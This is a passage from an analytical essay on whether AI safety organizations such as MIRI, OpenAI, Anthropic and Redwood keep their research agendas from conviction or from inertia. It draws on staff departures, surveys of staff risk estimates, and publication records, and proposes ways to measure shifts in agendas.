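Someone who knew each person's earlier views could check whether doubt was driving people out. If the seven had left for reasons unrelated to the agenda, there would be only about a 3% chance that at least six of them were doubters. But even if doubt was driving people out, that would not show that the organization was inert, because a principled organization also loses people who disagree with its premises, and may work better without constant argument about them. A doubter's departure is therefore about equally probable under principled specialization and institutional inertia, a likelihood ratio close to 1.

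When staff who doubt the agenda leave, it becomes harder for the organization to respond if its reasons for the agenda later fail. Half the staff might have supported a proposal to drop the agenda before the departures, but fewer than a third would afterwards. The field as a whole may lose nothing, since the six doubters can join groups whose assumptions they share.

### What happened to MIRI's agent foundations researchers

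MIRI's leaders ended its agent foundations team after losing confidence that the work would produce useful results in time. Because the researchers did not choose to leave, their case is better evidence than resignations of what MIRI had been contributing. If they continued the work without MIRI's salaries, MIRI was not what kept them on the topic.

In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month "to continue their work as independent researchers". Senior leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or sponsoring it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided to part ways.

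Abram Demski, a member of the team, put it more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), writing on August 8 that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. A list of departures based on MIRI's announcement might record researchers who went independent, while one based on Demski's post would record layoffs.

Demski planned to continue. His main topic is the "tiling agents" problem, the question of when an agent that can modify itself will choose to keep certain properties, such as its safety constraints. If an AI system would remove those constraints given the chance, its designers have to make sure it never gets the chance. More broadly, the problem is about when one intelligence can trust another without being able to predict it in detail, just as people trust a chess program to win without knowing which moves it will make.

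Demski took months to find the money. He described the search in a grant request written in December 2024 and posted about six months later on Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. One fund gave him $10,000 but then rejected his full application, another had not given a definite answer, and small donors were contributing about $2,000 a month. A private donor eventually agreed to provide about $100,000. Demski had set his salary at 60% of what he thought he could earn elsewhere, so working full-time meant giving up at least $83,000 a year.

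In 2026, MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, listed Abram Demski as an independent researcher on agent foundations. According to the MATS page *Abram Demski*, the stream he mentors is still about when people can justifiably trust AI systems.

Demski kept his agenda after losing his job, his employer's confidence and a good part of his income. Institutional inertia can't explain that, but personal habit might, since he first attended a MIRI workshop in 2012 and had worked on the team full time since 2017. He also seems to have had reasons, since several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he would do more good by continuing than by switching, which is an argument from comparative advantage. In his grant request he named slow progress as the biggest problem with his research, and noted that work this abstract often takes decades to find an application. He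 estimated a 75% chance that he would spend at least 60% of the following year on tiling, so he accepted that he might change his mind.

Less is known about what the other researchers did. Demski wrote that people who had once worked on tiling had "moved on to other things", and that apart from students he was about to mentor, he knew of nobody else who was continuing. He thought this was partly because people expected powerful AI soon. His remark is compatible with MIRI's announcement, because tiling was only one of the team's topics and a former member could have dropped it while continuing with agent foundations. He also did not say when the others stopped. If they stopped because MIRI no longer paid them, the institution had been sustaining the work, but if they stopped years earlier, their own judgment is a likelier explanation. Public accounts don't give enough detail to settle this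 or to count how many members kept their research.

One reader of MIRI's announcement had drafted an open letter against closing the team, but changed their mind after talking to its members. The reader decided the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying in "an org which was not hopeful about their work." But the reader reported that the group had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. MIRI may have done more to keep the members together as a group than to sustain their individual convictions.

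### Resignations and reorganizations at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

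Leike objected that OpenAI gave the research too few resources, but he had not lost faith in it. He joined Anthropic the same month to continue working on the problem. His resignation is therefore evidence that he was more committed to the agenda than OpenAI was. The other eight departures are weak evidence on their own, because each person may have left for a different reason.

According to the MIRI newsletter, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in 2024 that people who left OpenAI were subject to an agreement that barred them indefinitely from criticizing the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Breaking it could cost them equity they had already earned. OpenAI later told former employees that it would not enforce these terms. In Hirschman's terms, the company had been asking people to give up voice as a condition of exit. Researchers who left OpenAI quietly before then may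 therefore still have had complaints.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken up another team and moved its seven employees to other teams, so the breakup was not a wave of resignations. The leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". Despite its name, the team had little to do with alignment research. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI called it a "support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, and said its members were doing similar work in their new roles. Outsiders can't check whether the work is similar, because the company did not disclose the roles.

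Executives decide on a reorganization, so it is evidence of their priorities but not of whether the people they move still believe in their work. Achiam left in July 2026, after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI's Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), a summary of a report in *Wired*, says he told staff that no single incident had caused his decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab. A count that treated the reassigned staff as departures would record seven in February, when nobody had left, and one more in July.

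In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and reassigned its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a register of AI incidents. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Achiam and three others who had recently left: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year.

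Commercial leaders were leaving too. That month Fortune (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer had left, also after less than a year, as had Brad Lightcap, who had been chief operating officer for four years. Fidji Simo had stepped back from another senior post in July to look after her health. OpenAI was preparing to go public, a time when companies often replace executives and employees think about what their equity is worth.

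Lists of names do not show whether safety staff were leaving unusually fast. If 10 of a company's 100 safety researchers and 200 of its 2,000 other employees leave in a year, both groups have lost 10%, but a reporter who covers only AI safety may see the ten resignations as an exodus. If 20 safety researchers left instead, something about their work would probably be driving them out, though it could be the company's conduct rather than the research.

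### Two resignations from Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. His post had more than 115 million views within days. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, so he had no safety agenda of his own to reject. Coxon, who was leaving the industry altogether, thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

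Coxon's threat model does not explain why he left, because colleagues who stayed share it. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and put the probability that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quotes Sam Marks, who wrote, speaking for himself, that more senior employees are more concerned and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

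Pay does not explain Coxon's departure either. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Giving up that much money makes it more believable that he meant what he said, but it does not show which of the five things he was rejecting.

Coxon objected mainly to Anthropic's conduct, and mostly to conduct he expected in the future. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but thought that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. According to Nolan, he described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but being "locked in a race to get there first". None of this concerns whether interpretability or any other line of safety research is worth pursuing.

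The most relevant statement about research came from Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. A critic could ask why the company then continues its research agendas. Hubinger could answer that it should keep working on the problem because it is unsolved.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Coxon also used his departure to call on other staff to rethink their work. If some of them leave too, Anthropic's remaining employees will be more likely to think a careful company should build dangerous technology before a careless one does, but their views on particular research agendas could stay as mixed as before.

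Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 is closer to research, because he led the company's Safeguards Research team. In his letter, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes at length, he warned that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises. But he also wrote, "I've achieved what I wanted to here," and listed finished projects, including defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He planned to write and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

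Press summaries presented his reasons differently. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported him saying that the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most, and connected this with concerns about bioterrorism. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026) quotes him as saying he had seen how hard it is to act on one's values "within myself, within the organisation". He did not name a research dispute or a decision he opposed. NDTV also mentions two other Anthropic researchers who had left the week before to "start something new", but they attracted much less attention.

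Sharma's case shows the risk of judging people's motives only by what they do after they leave. Demski continued his research after leaving MIRI, which suggested conviction. Sharma stopped his when he left his job, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the institution had kept him at it. But people also stop when they have finished what they came to do.

### Departure data that could tell the explanations apart

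No systematic dataset of departures from AI safety organizations appears to exist. The public record consists of news reports, farewell posts and a few incident registers, all of which overrepresent famous people and dramatic exits. A useful dataset would cover every departure from an organization over several years, including those that received no publicity.

A study of departures would need each leaver's stated reason, in their own words and specific enough to place in one of the five categories. Reasons given to an independent interviewer would be better evidence than public ones, because a departing employee may want a reference or still own shares. Joe Carlsmith, who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, published an unusually full account of his thinking. He showed it to both organizations' communications staff first, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

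The dataset would also need each leaver's next employer and research topic. Carlsmith's post gives both. He was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. People who take the same research elsewhere have probably rejected their old employer, while those who keep the threat model but change methods have probably rejected the agenda. The second group is the most informative, especially when the change costs them money.

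The dates of departures matter because a disappointing result gives people a reason to reconsider. If a group of 20 usually loses three people a year, or 0.75 a quarter, and departures are independent, the chance that four or more leave in a given quarter is less than 1%. Four departures in the quarter after a bad result would suggest that the result contributed. Bonuses, share sales and reorganizations also cause people to leave together, so the researcher would have to know when those happened. Departures just before a result becomes public may be informative too, since insiders often see it first.

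The dataset would also need turnover rates for comparison, both from other teams in the same company and from similar groups whose research was going well. If a group with a stalled agenda loses people no faster than these others, its departures are weak evidence.

Such data would show whether staff had turned against an agenda, but they would help show whether its leaders kept it out of inertia only if they also covered how the leaders handled the objections. The strongest evidence of inertia would be several people leaving soon after a bad result, all with the same research objection, which the organization never answered. ARC, by contrast, answered Matolcsi in public.

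## Staff surveys, interviews and open dissent

A departure is evidence of at most what one person thought when they left. Surveys can reach the people who stay and keep an agenda going. Since 2020, several organizations and individuals have polled AI safety staff, but nearly all asked how dangerous AI is or when it will arrive, and few asked whether staff believe in their own employer's work.

### What a survey would have to measure

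An organization can keep its threat model without keeping its agenda, or the reverse, so a survey needs separate questions about how likely each staff member thinks the threat model is and which agenda they would choose if the organization were starting afresh.

The second question is meant to exclude switching costs, but these may justify keeping methods the group should never have adopted. So a third question is needed: should the group change direction today, given those costs?

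| Believes the threat model | Would choose this agenda afresh | Would change it now, despite the cost | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Staff support the agenda |
| Yes | No | No | Switching costs justify staying |
| Yes | No | Yes | The agenda has outlived its reasons |
| No | No | Yes | The threat model and the agenda have both lost support |

Each person would have to answer once on arrival and again later. Asking people today what they believed when they joined is less reliable, because they tend to remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were.

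### Two staff polls from 2023

In fall 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers how many years remained until artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of tasks. It reported the results in a note to the strategy post that announced its turn to policy. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. Most researchers predicted under ten years, but one said 52. MIRI did not say how many people answered. If ten did, the average without the 52 would have been 10.4 years.

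The poll shows that MIRI's staff disagreed about a premise of the new strategy. MIRI was moving away from research partly because it doubted that research would pay off in time, and a researcher who expected AGI in 52 years had much less reason to worry about that. The poll does not measure belief in MIRI's threat model, since someone with that forecast may still expect AGI to be fatal.

MIRI also published a staff member's objection in the same post. It is signed "Lisa", apparently Lisa Thiergart, whom the post thanks for her comments. She accepted that a push on policy and communications could help in the short term but wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers. She wanted the research to support regulation rather than continue the old agenda, for example by working out how safety standards could use measurements correctly. She also expected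 more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from new laws in the next one to three years.

MIRI's leaders printed Thiergart's objection beside their own decision, which makes it easier for others to object and is some evidence that staff could speak freely. But one note does not show how many people agreed with it, and MIRI published no poll on that question. Thiergart was also objecting to a change. Published staff objections to an agenda the organization was keeping would be stronger evidence against inertia, because its leaders would be publicizing doubts about a plan they still had to defend to funders.

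Conjecture, an AI safety company that started in London in early 2022, polled its staff in April 2023 and received 23 responses (Conjecture, 2023). It did not report its staff size, so the response rate is unknown. Respondents estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 70% and the mean was 59%, and nobody answered below 10%. With deliberate misuse of AI included, the median rose to 80% and the mean to 71%.

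These staff clearly believed in the danger their company was working on. But nobody had recorded what they believed when they joined, and Conjecture did not ask them about its research agenda. The questions also gave no time frame, which was the respondents' main complaint.

In the same survey, Conjecture asked staff when AGI would arrive, using a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the public forecast was 2031. The most common of the 18 answers were 2030 and 2035, and Conjecture concluded that the public forecast had probably influenced its staff. If so, a number that the director repeats at staff meetings may influence staff more than a public forecast does.

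### Comparing one employer with another

The clearest comparison between employers comes from one of the oldest surveys. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (about 38%) replied.

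In his second question, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been, because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. In the discussion that followed, he broke down the answers by employer.

| Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All who named an employer other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
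| No employer named | 45% | 35% |

The gap between MIRI and the rest is large, but the MIRI figures come from five people. Bensinger sent the survey to 17 of his colleagues, so the other 12 either did not reply or did not name their employer. If those 12 had all answered 30%, the average at MIRI would have been 45%. Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One who answered 50% said they would have answered about 15% under a narrower reading.

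Bensinger first predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organizations would put more than a 10% probability on a claim close to his first question, that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse. Of the 19 respondents who fitted his description, 11 (58%) did. He thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but that he should also have been less confident. If a well-connected insider can be this wrong about his peers, outsiders should not assume that they know what an organization's staff think from what its leaders publish.

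A second survey, from August 2020, reached a larger and more varied group. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers which kinds of AI catastrophe they found most likely, and 75 (56%) replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option.

| Scenario | What happens |
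|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking AI | Many systems learn to seek influence, then fail catastrophically |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI pursues what people can measure instead of what they care about |
| War | AI makes a war between humans catastrophic |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe |

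The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other", but respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the options. Respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This survey includes the closest thing to a measure of how respondents' beliefs changed over time. Of those who replied, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. That scenario had been the field's best-known threat model, so most respondents had evidently changed their initial views. But Clarke and colleagues warn that respondents may have come to think other scenarios likelier without finding the original less plausible. The figure also relies on respondents'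 memory and leaves out people who had quit the field. The published results are not broken down by employer, so readers can't use them to check whether staff revised their views more at some organizations than at others.

The two surveys produced different estimates of the overall danger. Clarke and colleagues also asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI of any kind. One of them reported a mean of 23% and a median of 10%, against 40% and 30% for Bensinger's narrower question. MIRI's staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other. This explains only part of the gap, because Bensinger's mean would still have been about 35% without those five. Bensinger pointed to the other survey's answer options as another cause. Fourteen were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal.

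*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research group FAR.AI, is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. One question, close to the fresh-start question, was which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, and how. The interviewer asked people to answer from their own view of the world and avoid deferring to others. The experts were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (which tries to work out a network's computations step by step), tests of a model's outward behavior, and governance.

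Seven interviewees accepted some version of a takeover by misaligned AI as the most likely catastrophe, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight did not necessarily doubt it, because not every topic came up in every interview. When asked about the field's mistakes, some interviewees mentioned insularity and too little independent thought. These complaints about conformity came from people inside the field, but interviewees reached no consensus on its mistakes, and the complaints were not about particular organizations.

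Several interviewees also criticized MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to take part, which leaves a gap where the interviews would be most useful. Some quotes name the interviewee, though, so a researcher could ask those people the same questions again. Many interviewees spoke before Google DeepMind's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks, so it would be useful to know who still favors interpretability and where they work now.

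No public survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare staff across AI safety organizations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines why prominent researchers' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from effectively zero to 99%, but it focuses on differences between individuals. The 2021 figures are therefore the best available, though the field has changed a great deal since then.

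### What agreement among colleagues can show

If a new survey did report each person's answer and employer, one could summarize it by comparing the variation in answers between organizations with the variation within them. In the two imaginary pairs of organizations below, each organization has five staff, who each give their probability for the same threat model.

| | First staff | Second staff | Share of variance between organizations |
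|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 60, 65, 70, 75, 80% | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30% | 93% |
| Pair B | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90% | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80% | 3% |

In pair A, the averages are 70% and 20%, so each organization is 25 points from the overall average of 45%. The variance between organizations is 25², or 625. Within each organization, answers differ from the organization's average by 0, 5 or 10 points, which gives a variance of 50. Differences between organizations therefore account for 625/675, or 93%, of the total variance. In pair B, the averages are 10 points apart, so the variance between organizations is 25, while the variance within them is 800. Differences between organizations account for 25/825, or 3%, of the total.

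Someone who knew where a person in pair A worked could guess their answer to within ten points, but the same knowledge would hardly help in pair B. At least three different histories could have produced the pattern in pair A, so it does not establish inertia.

The first is principled. Five people who find the same argument convincing may start an organization to act on it, and nobody should be surprised that they agree. The second is selective hiring of people who already share the view. The third is conformity. People arrive with a range of opinions and drift toward their colleagues', or learn to report the answer their colleagues expect. (Departures of doubters can also make a staff more uniform.)

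Answers from the time of hiring would help separate these histories. If the first staff in pair A already answered 60–80% when they arrived, hiring or shared conviction explains their agreement. If their answers ranged from 10% to 90% when they arrived, something changed their minds afterward. It may have been evidence they learned from working on the problem every day.

Suppose newcomers to one organization raise their estimates by 20 points in two years, while newcomers to another, who started with similar views, lower theirs by 20. Both groups saw the same published research, so that research alone cannot explain the difference. Their colleagues probably influenced them, either with good arguments that the other group had not heard or through social pressure. Having each group read the other's best arguments would test this directly. If the gap shrank, missing information was part of the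 cause.

Pair B does not rule out inertia either. Staff can disagree widely about the danger and still continue the same work because nobody wants to reopen the question of what to do. Differences in their beliefs about a threat model are not evidence about the agenda unless they also answer the questions about the agenda.

In small organizations, one person's answer can change the result substantially. If the person who answered 60% in the first staff had answered 10%, the share of variance between the organizations would fall from 93% to 53%. A divided staff could therefore look united if a single dissenter did not answer the survey, and dissenters may have more reason than others not to answer.

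### Private doubt about an unchanged agenda

Surveys and interviews would be most informative if they showed that staff privately doubt an agenda their organization keeps. Staff know the work well, so if most of them think the reasons for the agenda no longer hold, and would change direction even after accounting for everything they would lose by switching, something other than those reasons is probably keeping it in place.

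Suppose, for illustration, that a majority of staff would change the agenda now at 40% of inert organizations and 5% of principled ones. Finding such a majority would have a likelihood ratio of 8, larger than any in the earlier examples, and would raise the probability of inertia from 50% to 89%. Finding that most staff support the agenda would be much less informative, lowering the probability only to 39%, because an inert organization can also hire and keep people who like what it does.

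Most of the staff may doubt the agenda even at a principled organization, because a majority can be wrong. A director may know of results that the staff have not seen, or may be better at judging long-term research. Doubt also varies over time, and a survey in the month after a failed project would probably find more of it than one six months later. A doubtful majority is therefore a sign of inertia when it persists and the leaders neither answer its objections nor change course.

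Matolcsi's doubts about ARC, for example, do not meet this standard, because nobody outside ARC knows what the rest of the staff would have said at the time.

It would also help to ask staff to guess how their colleagues answered. If 60% would change the agenda but each person thinks only 20% would, the doubters are keeping quiet because they believe few others agree. An organization in this position could keep its agenda for years even though a single open vote would change it. Bensinger's failed prediction suggests that researchers do misjudge one another, though he overestimated how much others agreed with him, while these doubters would underestimate it.

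### Reasons to hold back

All of this evidence depends on honest answers. One researcher who took the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving a 65% probability to things they thought respected colleagues would put at 10%. They gave their real estimate in the survey, but noticed that they had unintentionally given lower numbers in two conversations with people who might find high ones off-putting. Bensinger argued that this pressure is common because calling a risk probable makes someone sound like a crank, while calling it unlikely but worth attention makes them sound like a sober scientist.

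Social pressure can also push people to overstate their concern. Bensinger acknowledged that his respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he considered the risk high, so they might have raised their answers to suit him. Shlegeris's "purity test" would likewise discourage people from admitting that they worry less about AI takeover than their friends do. Adding a fixed amount to everyone's answers therefore can't correct a survey, because the correction depends on who is asking and whom the respondent wants to impress.

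Organizations have their own reasons to sound confident. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say the first version of Redwood's first paper, on making a classifier resist attempts to fool it, made the results sound more impressive than they were. After critics objected, Redwood published an apology and a more cautious account. Shlegeris says Redwood was competing with Anthropic for recruits and felt pressure to project competence. He also says he thought at the time that Anthropic was presenting its work dishonestly. This is weak evidence about Anthropic because he was competing with it for recruits, but his admission about Redwood is better evidence because it counts against his own organization.

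Anthropic's chief executive has publicly committed the company to interpretability, and some employees have a financial stake in its success, so it is an obvious place to ask whether staff hold back doubts about an agenda. Some do speak up. Marks criticized interpretability and Hubinger criticized alignment work, both under their own names and without losing their jobs. But the public record includes only people who felt free to criticize, so it can't show how many others stayed silent. Outsiders' secondhand impressions can't settle the question either, especially if those outsiders, like Redwood's leaders, have concluded that their own interpretability work was a mistake. Settling it would require an anonymous survey of Anthropic's staff.

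### Protecting honest answers

The simplest protection is to have an outside body run the survey and keep individual answers from the employer. That body would also have to decide what to publish. MIRI's report that one researcher answered 52 years is harmless, but if a ten-person nonprofit reported that "one researcher considers the agenda worthless", colleagues could probably guess who it was, even without a name.

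Bensinger removed names from the survey answers and shuffled their order before posting them. Respondents could choose whether to name their employer, and 17 of the 44 did not. Those 17 gave higher estimates on average than respondents who named an employer other than MIRI, so the missing affiliations may have hidden differences between employers.

Another method, randomized response, makes dissent deniable. Everyone privately tosses a coin before answering whether the group should change its agenda. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer honestly. A "yes" then reveals little about any one person, but the share of staff who want a change can still be estimated. If 70% of the staff say "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 20% come from the half who answered honestly, so about 40% of the staff want a change.

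The coin tosses add noise. The estimate of 40% would have a standard error of about 6 points with 200 staff, but about 20 points with 20 staff, so in the smaller group the true figure could easily be a small minority or a clear majority. The method therefore suits a large company much better than a nonprofit like ARC.

Small organizations could instead collect answers now and keep them sealed for several years. Each new researcher would record how likely they think the threat model is, which agenda they prefer and what would change their mind, then send this to an outside archive that the director cannot open. They would add an entry every year, including one when they leave. The archive would publish the answers after, say, five years, when most of the people involved would have less to lose. That would be too late to inform a funder's decision this year, but it would allow a comparison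 of researchers' earlier and later views, which no existing survey can provide.

Staff should answer a survey before any retreat or strategy meeting where leaders present their own views, since answers given afterward would partly reflect those views. The survey should offer as many answer options for high probabilities as for low ones. One reader of Bensinger's results also suggested asking each person for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that takes other people's opinions into account. If the second estimates were much closer together than the first, staff would be agreeing partly out of deference, and the spread of the first estimates would show how much their own reasoning differed.

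## Publication records and maps of the field

No survey of AI safety staff shows how their views changed, but organizations' publications are dated, so anyone can sort an organization's papers by topic and check whether its work changed after a bad result. Readers can also use reviews that map the whole field at one time to check whether groups work from different assumptions, as the portfolio defense requires.

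### Measuring how far an agenda has moved

A researcher can measure how much an organization's agenda changed between two years by sorting each year's papers by topic and calculating each topic's share of the total. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two years' shares gives a score from 0, if the shares are identical, to 1, if the two years have no topic in common.

| Topic (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
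|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 70% | 65% | 10% |
| AI control | 20% | 25% | 30% |
| Evaluations | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Shift since the previous year | | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Between years 1 and 2, interpretability loses 5 points and control gains 5. These changes add up to 10 points, and half of that is 5 points, or a shift of 0.05. Between years 2 and 3, the changes are 55, 5 and 50 points, which add up to 110 and give a shift of 0.55. The sum is halved because it counts each point twice, once in the topic that loses it and once in the topic that gains it. A shift of 0.55 therefore means that 55% of the organization's output moved to a different topic.

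The measure needs many papers to be reliable. Suppose an organization publishes ten papers a year and never changes its priorities, so each paper always has a 70%, 20% or 10% chance of falling into each of the three topics. Its measured shift from one year to the next would still average about 0.20 by chance alone. With 100 papers a year, the average would be about 0.07. An outsider should therefore ignore a shift of 0.05, but a shift of 0.55 would be unlikely to arise by chance even with ten papers. For a small nonprofit, an outsider may need to combine several years of papers.

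An organization that shifted 0.05 of its output in the same direction every year would have shifted half of it after ten years, though no single year would stand out. Comparing each year with the starting point as well as with the year before makes slow change easier to see.

A group's score for changing topics also depends on how the topics are divided. If sparse autoencoders and circuits count as separate topics, a team that moves between them scores as high as one that leaves interpretability for policy. One remedy is to weight each move by how different the topics are. With a weight of 0.2 for a move between two kinds of interpretability and 1 for a move from interpretability to control, moving 40% of a group's papers scores 0.08 in the first case and 0.40 in the second.

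A low shift, like other signs of persistence, is informative only if an observer knows when a group got a bad result and can compare that group with similar ones that did not.

### Diversity in AI research as a whole

The most relevant large study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022), is several years old and covers AI research in general, not safety. It analyzes preprints posted up to August 2020, using software that grouped words that tend to occur together in abstracts into more than 550 topics and gave each paper a mix of them. It measures diversity in three ways, which give different weight to how evenly papers are spread over topics and how far apart the topics are.

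An organization can shift its research between topics without becoming more or less diverse. One that goes from shares of 70/20/10 to 10/20/70 is exactly as diverse as before, but its shift is 0.60. Klinger and colleagues' results therefore show how wide a range of topics organizations covered, but give very little evidence of whether they changed their priorities.

On two of the three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Papers with a company author were less diverse than the rest on every measure, even in equal samples of 1,000 papers. A closer comparison of 188 organizations between 2018 and 2020 gave less clear results. Companies tended to be narrower, but the gap was more than twice its standard error in only three of the twelve estimates on the two measures that account for evenness. Some of the narrowest organizations were universities, including MIT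 and Stanford.

Organizations with more papers covered a wider range of topics. Individual organizations also seemed to become slightly more diverse over time, though this trend was mostly not statistically distinguishable from zero. Klinger and colleagues point out that the field could still stagnate if organizations were converging on the same topics. This matters for the portfolio defense because the field as a whole could lose variety even if each organization broadened its own research.

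Klinger and colleagues argue for policies that preserve diversity, but concede that some of that diversity may be dysfunctional. Academic researchers may stick to older topics out of "scholarly inertia", or because they lack the skills and equipment for newer methods. Counting topics doesn't distinguish these researchers from deliberate dissenters, who are sometimes right. The paper opens with a remark by the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum that backpropagation, the algorithm that now trains neural networks, was for decades "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything".

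### Newer counts of safety papers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closer to AI safety. It covers papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability made up about 20% of the companies' output (255 of 1,272 papers) and 14% of the universities' (438 of 3,140). The companies concentrated on testing and alignment, and gave little priority to risks that appear after a product's release.

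The same study counted each institution's papers on generative AI from 2020 to 2024 and found the largest decline at DeepMind, leaving Meta aside. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that around 2022 companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what their staff could publish, as they turned research into products. The decline in papers therefore doesn't show that DeepMind did less research.

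Other recent studies have collected relevant papers but have not measured how each organization's research changed from year to year. *Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the share of safety research among 69,290 papers by year and conference, not by organization. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) collected papers from a list of 35 labs and from other groups, among them MIRI, Redwood and Anthropic. Researchers could use that collection to measure each organization's yearly changes, but no published study appears to have done so.

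### Work that never reaches the record

This kind of calculation would be very inaccurate for MIRI. In late 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its new research private by default, partly because it feared that some results would help people build dangerous AI sooner. Suppose it then put half its effort into the new, private work and half into agent foundations, which it still published. A calculation from its papers would give a shift of 0, although the true shift was 0.50.

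Redwood's missing work is different because nobody decided to keep it secret. Before Redwood turned away from interpretability, Ryan Greenblatt spent a long time studying how small language models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behavior because it accounts for a good deal of a model's performance, whereas researchers often pick behavior they expect to be easy to explain. He found many overlapping rules of thumb, with corrections to the rules and corrections to those corrections. The only way he could see to reproduce the model's predictions was to train another model.

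Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that most of this work was never published. The work contributed to Shlegeris's view that what models do is "cursed and complicated", and so to Redwood's change of direction. Outsiders could read Redwood's published interpretability papers, including the neat account of how a model picks a name to complete a sentence, but not the messy results that helped persuade its leaders to stop. If other groups also leave their failures unpublished, their agendas will look more promising to outsiders than to the people working on them.

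Company review also keeps some papers out of the publication record. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. Review affects which research gets done as well, because some researchers avoid projects they doubt they could publish.

Expecting powerful AI soon is another reason not to write papers. Jacob Hilton, then the head of ARC, described how someone who expects it within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." Publications therefore probably underrepresent the people with the most urgent threat models, and counting papers more carefully can't correct for that.

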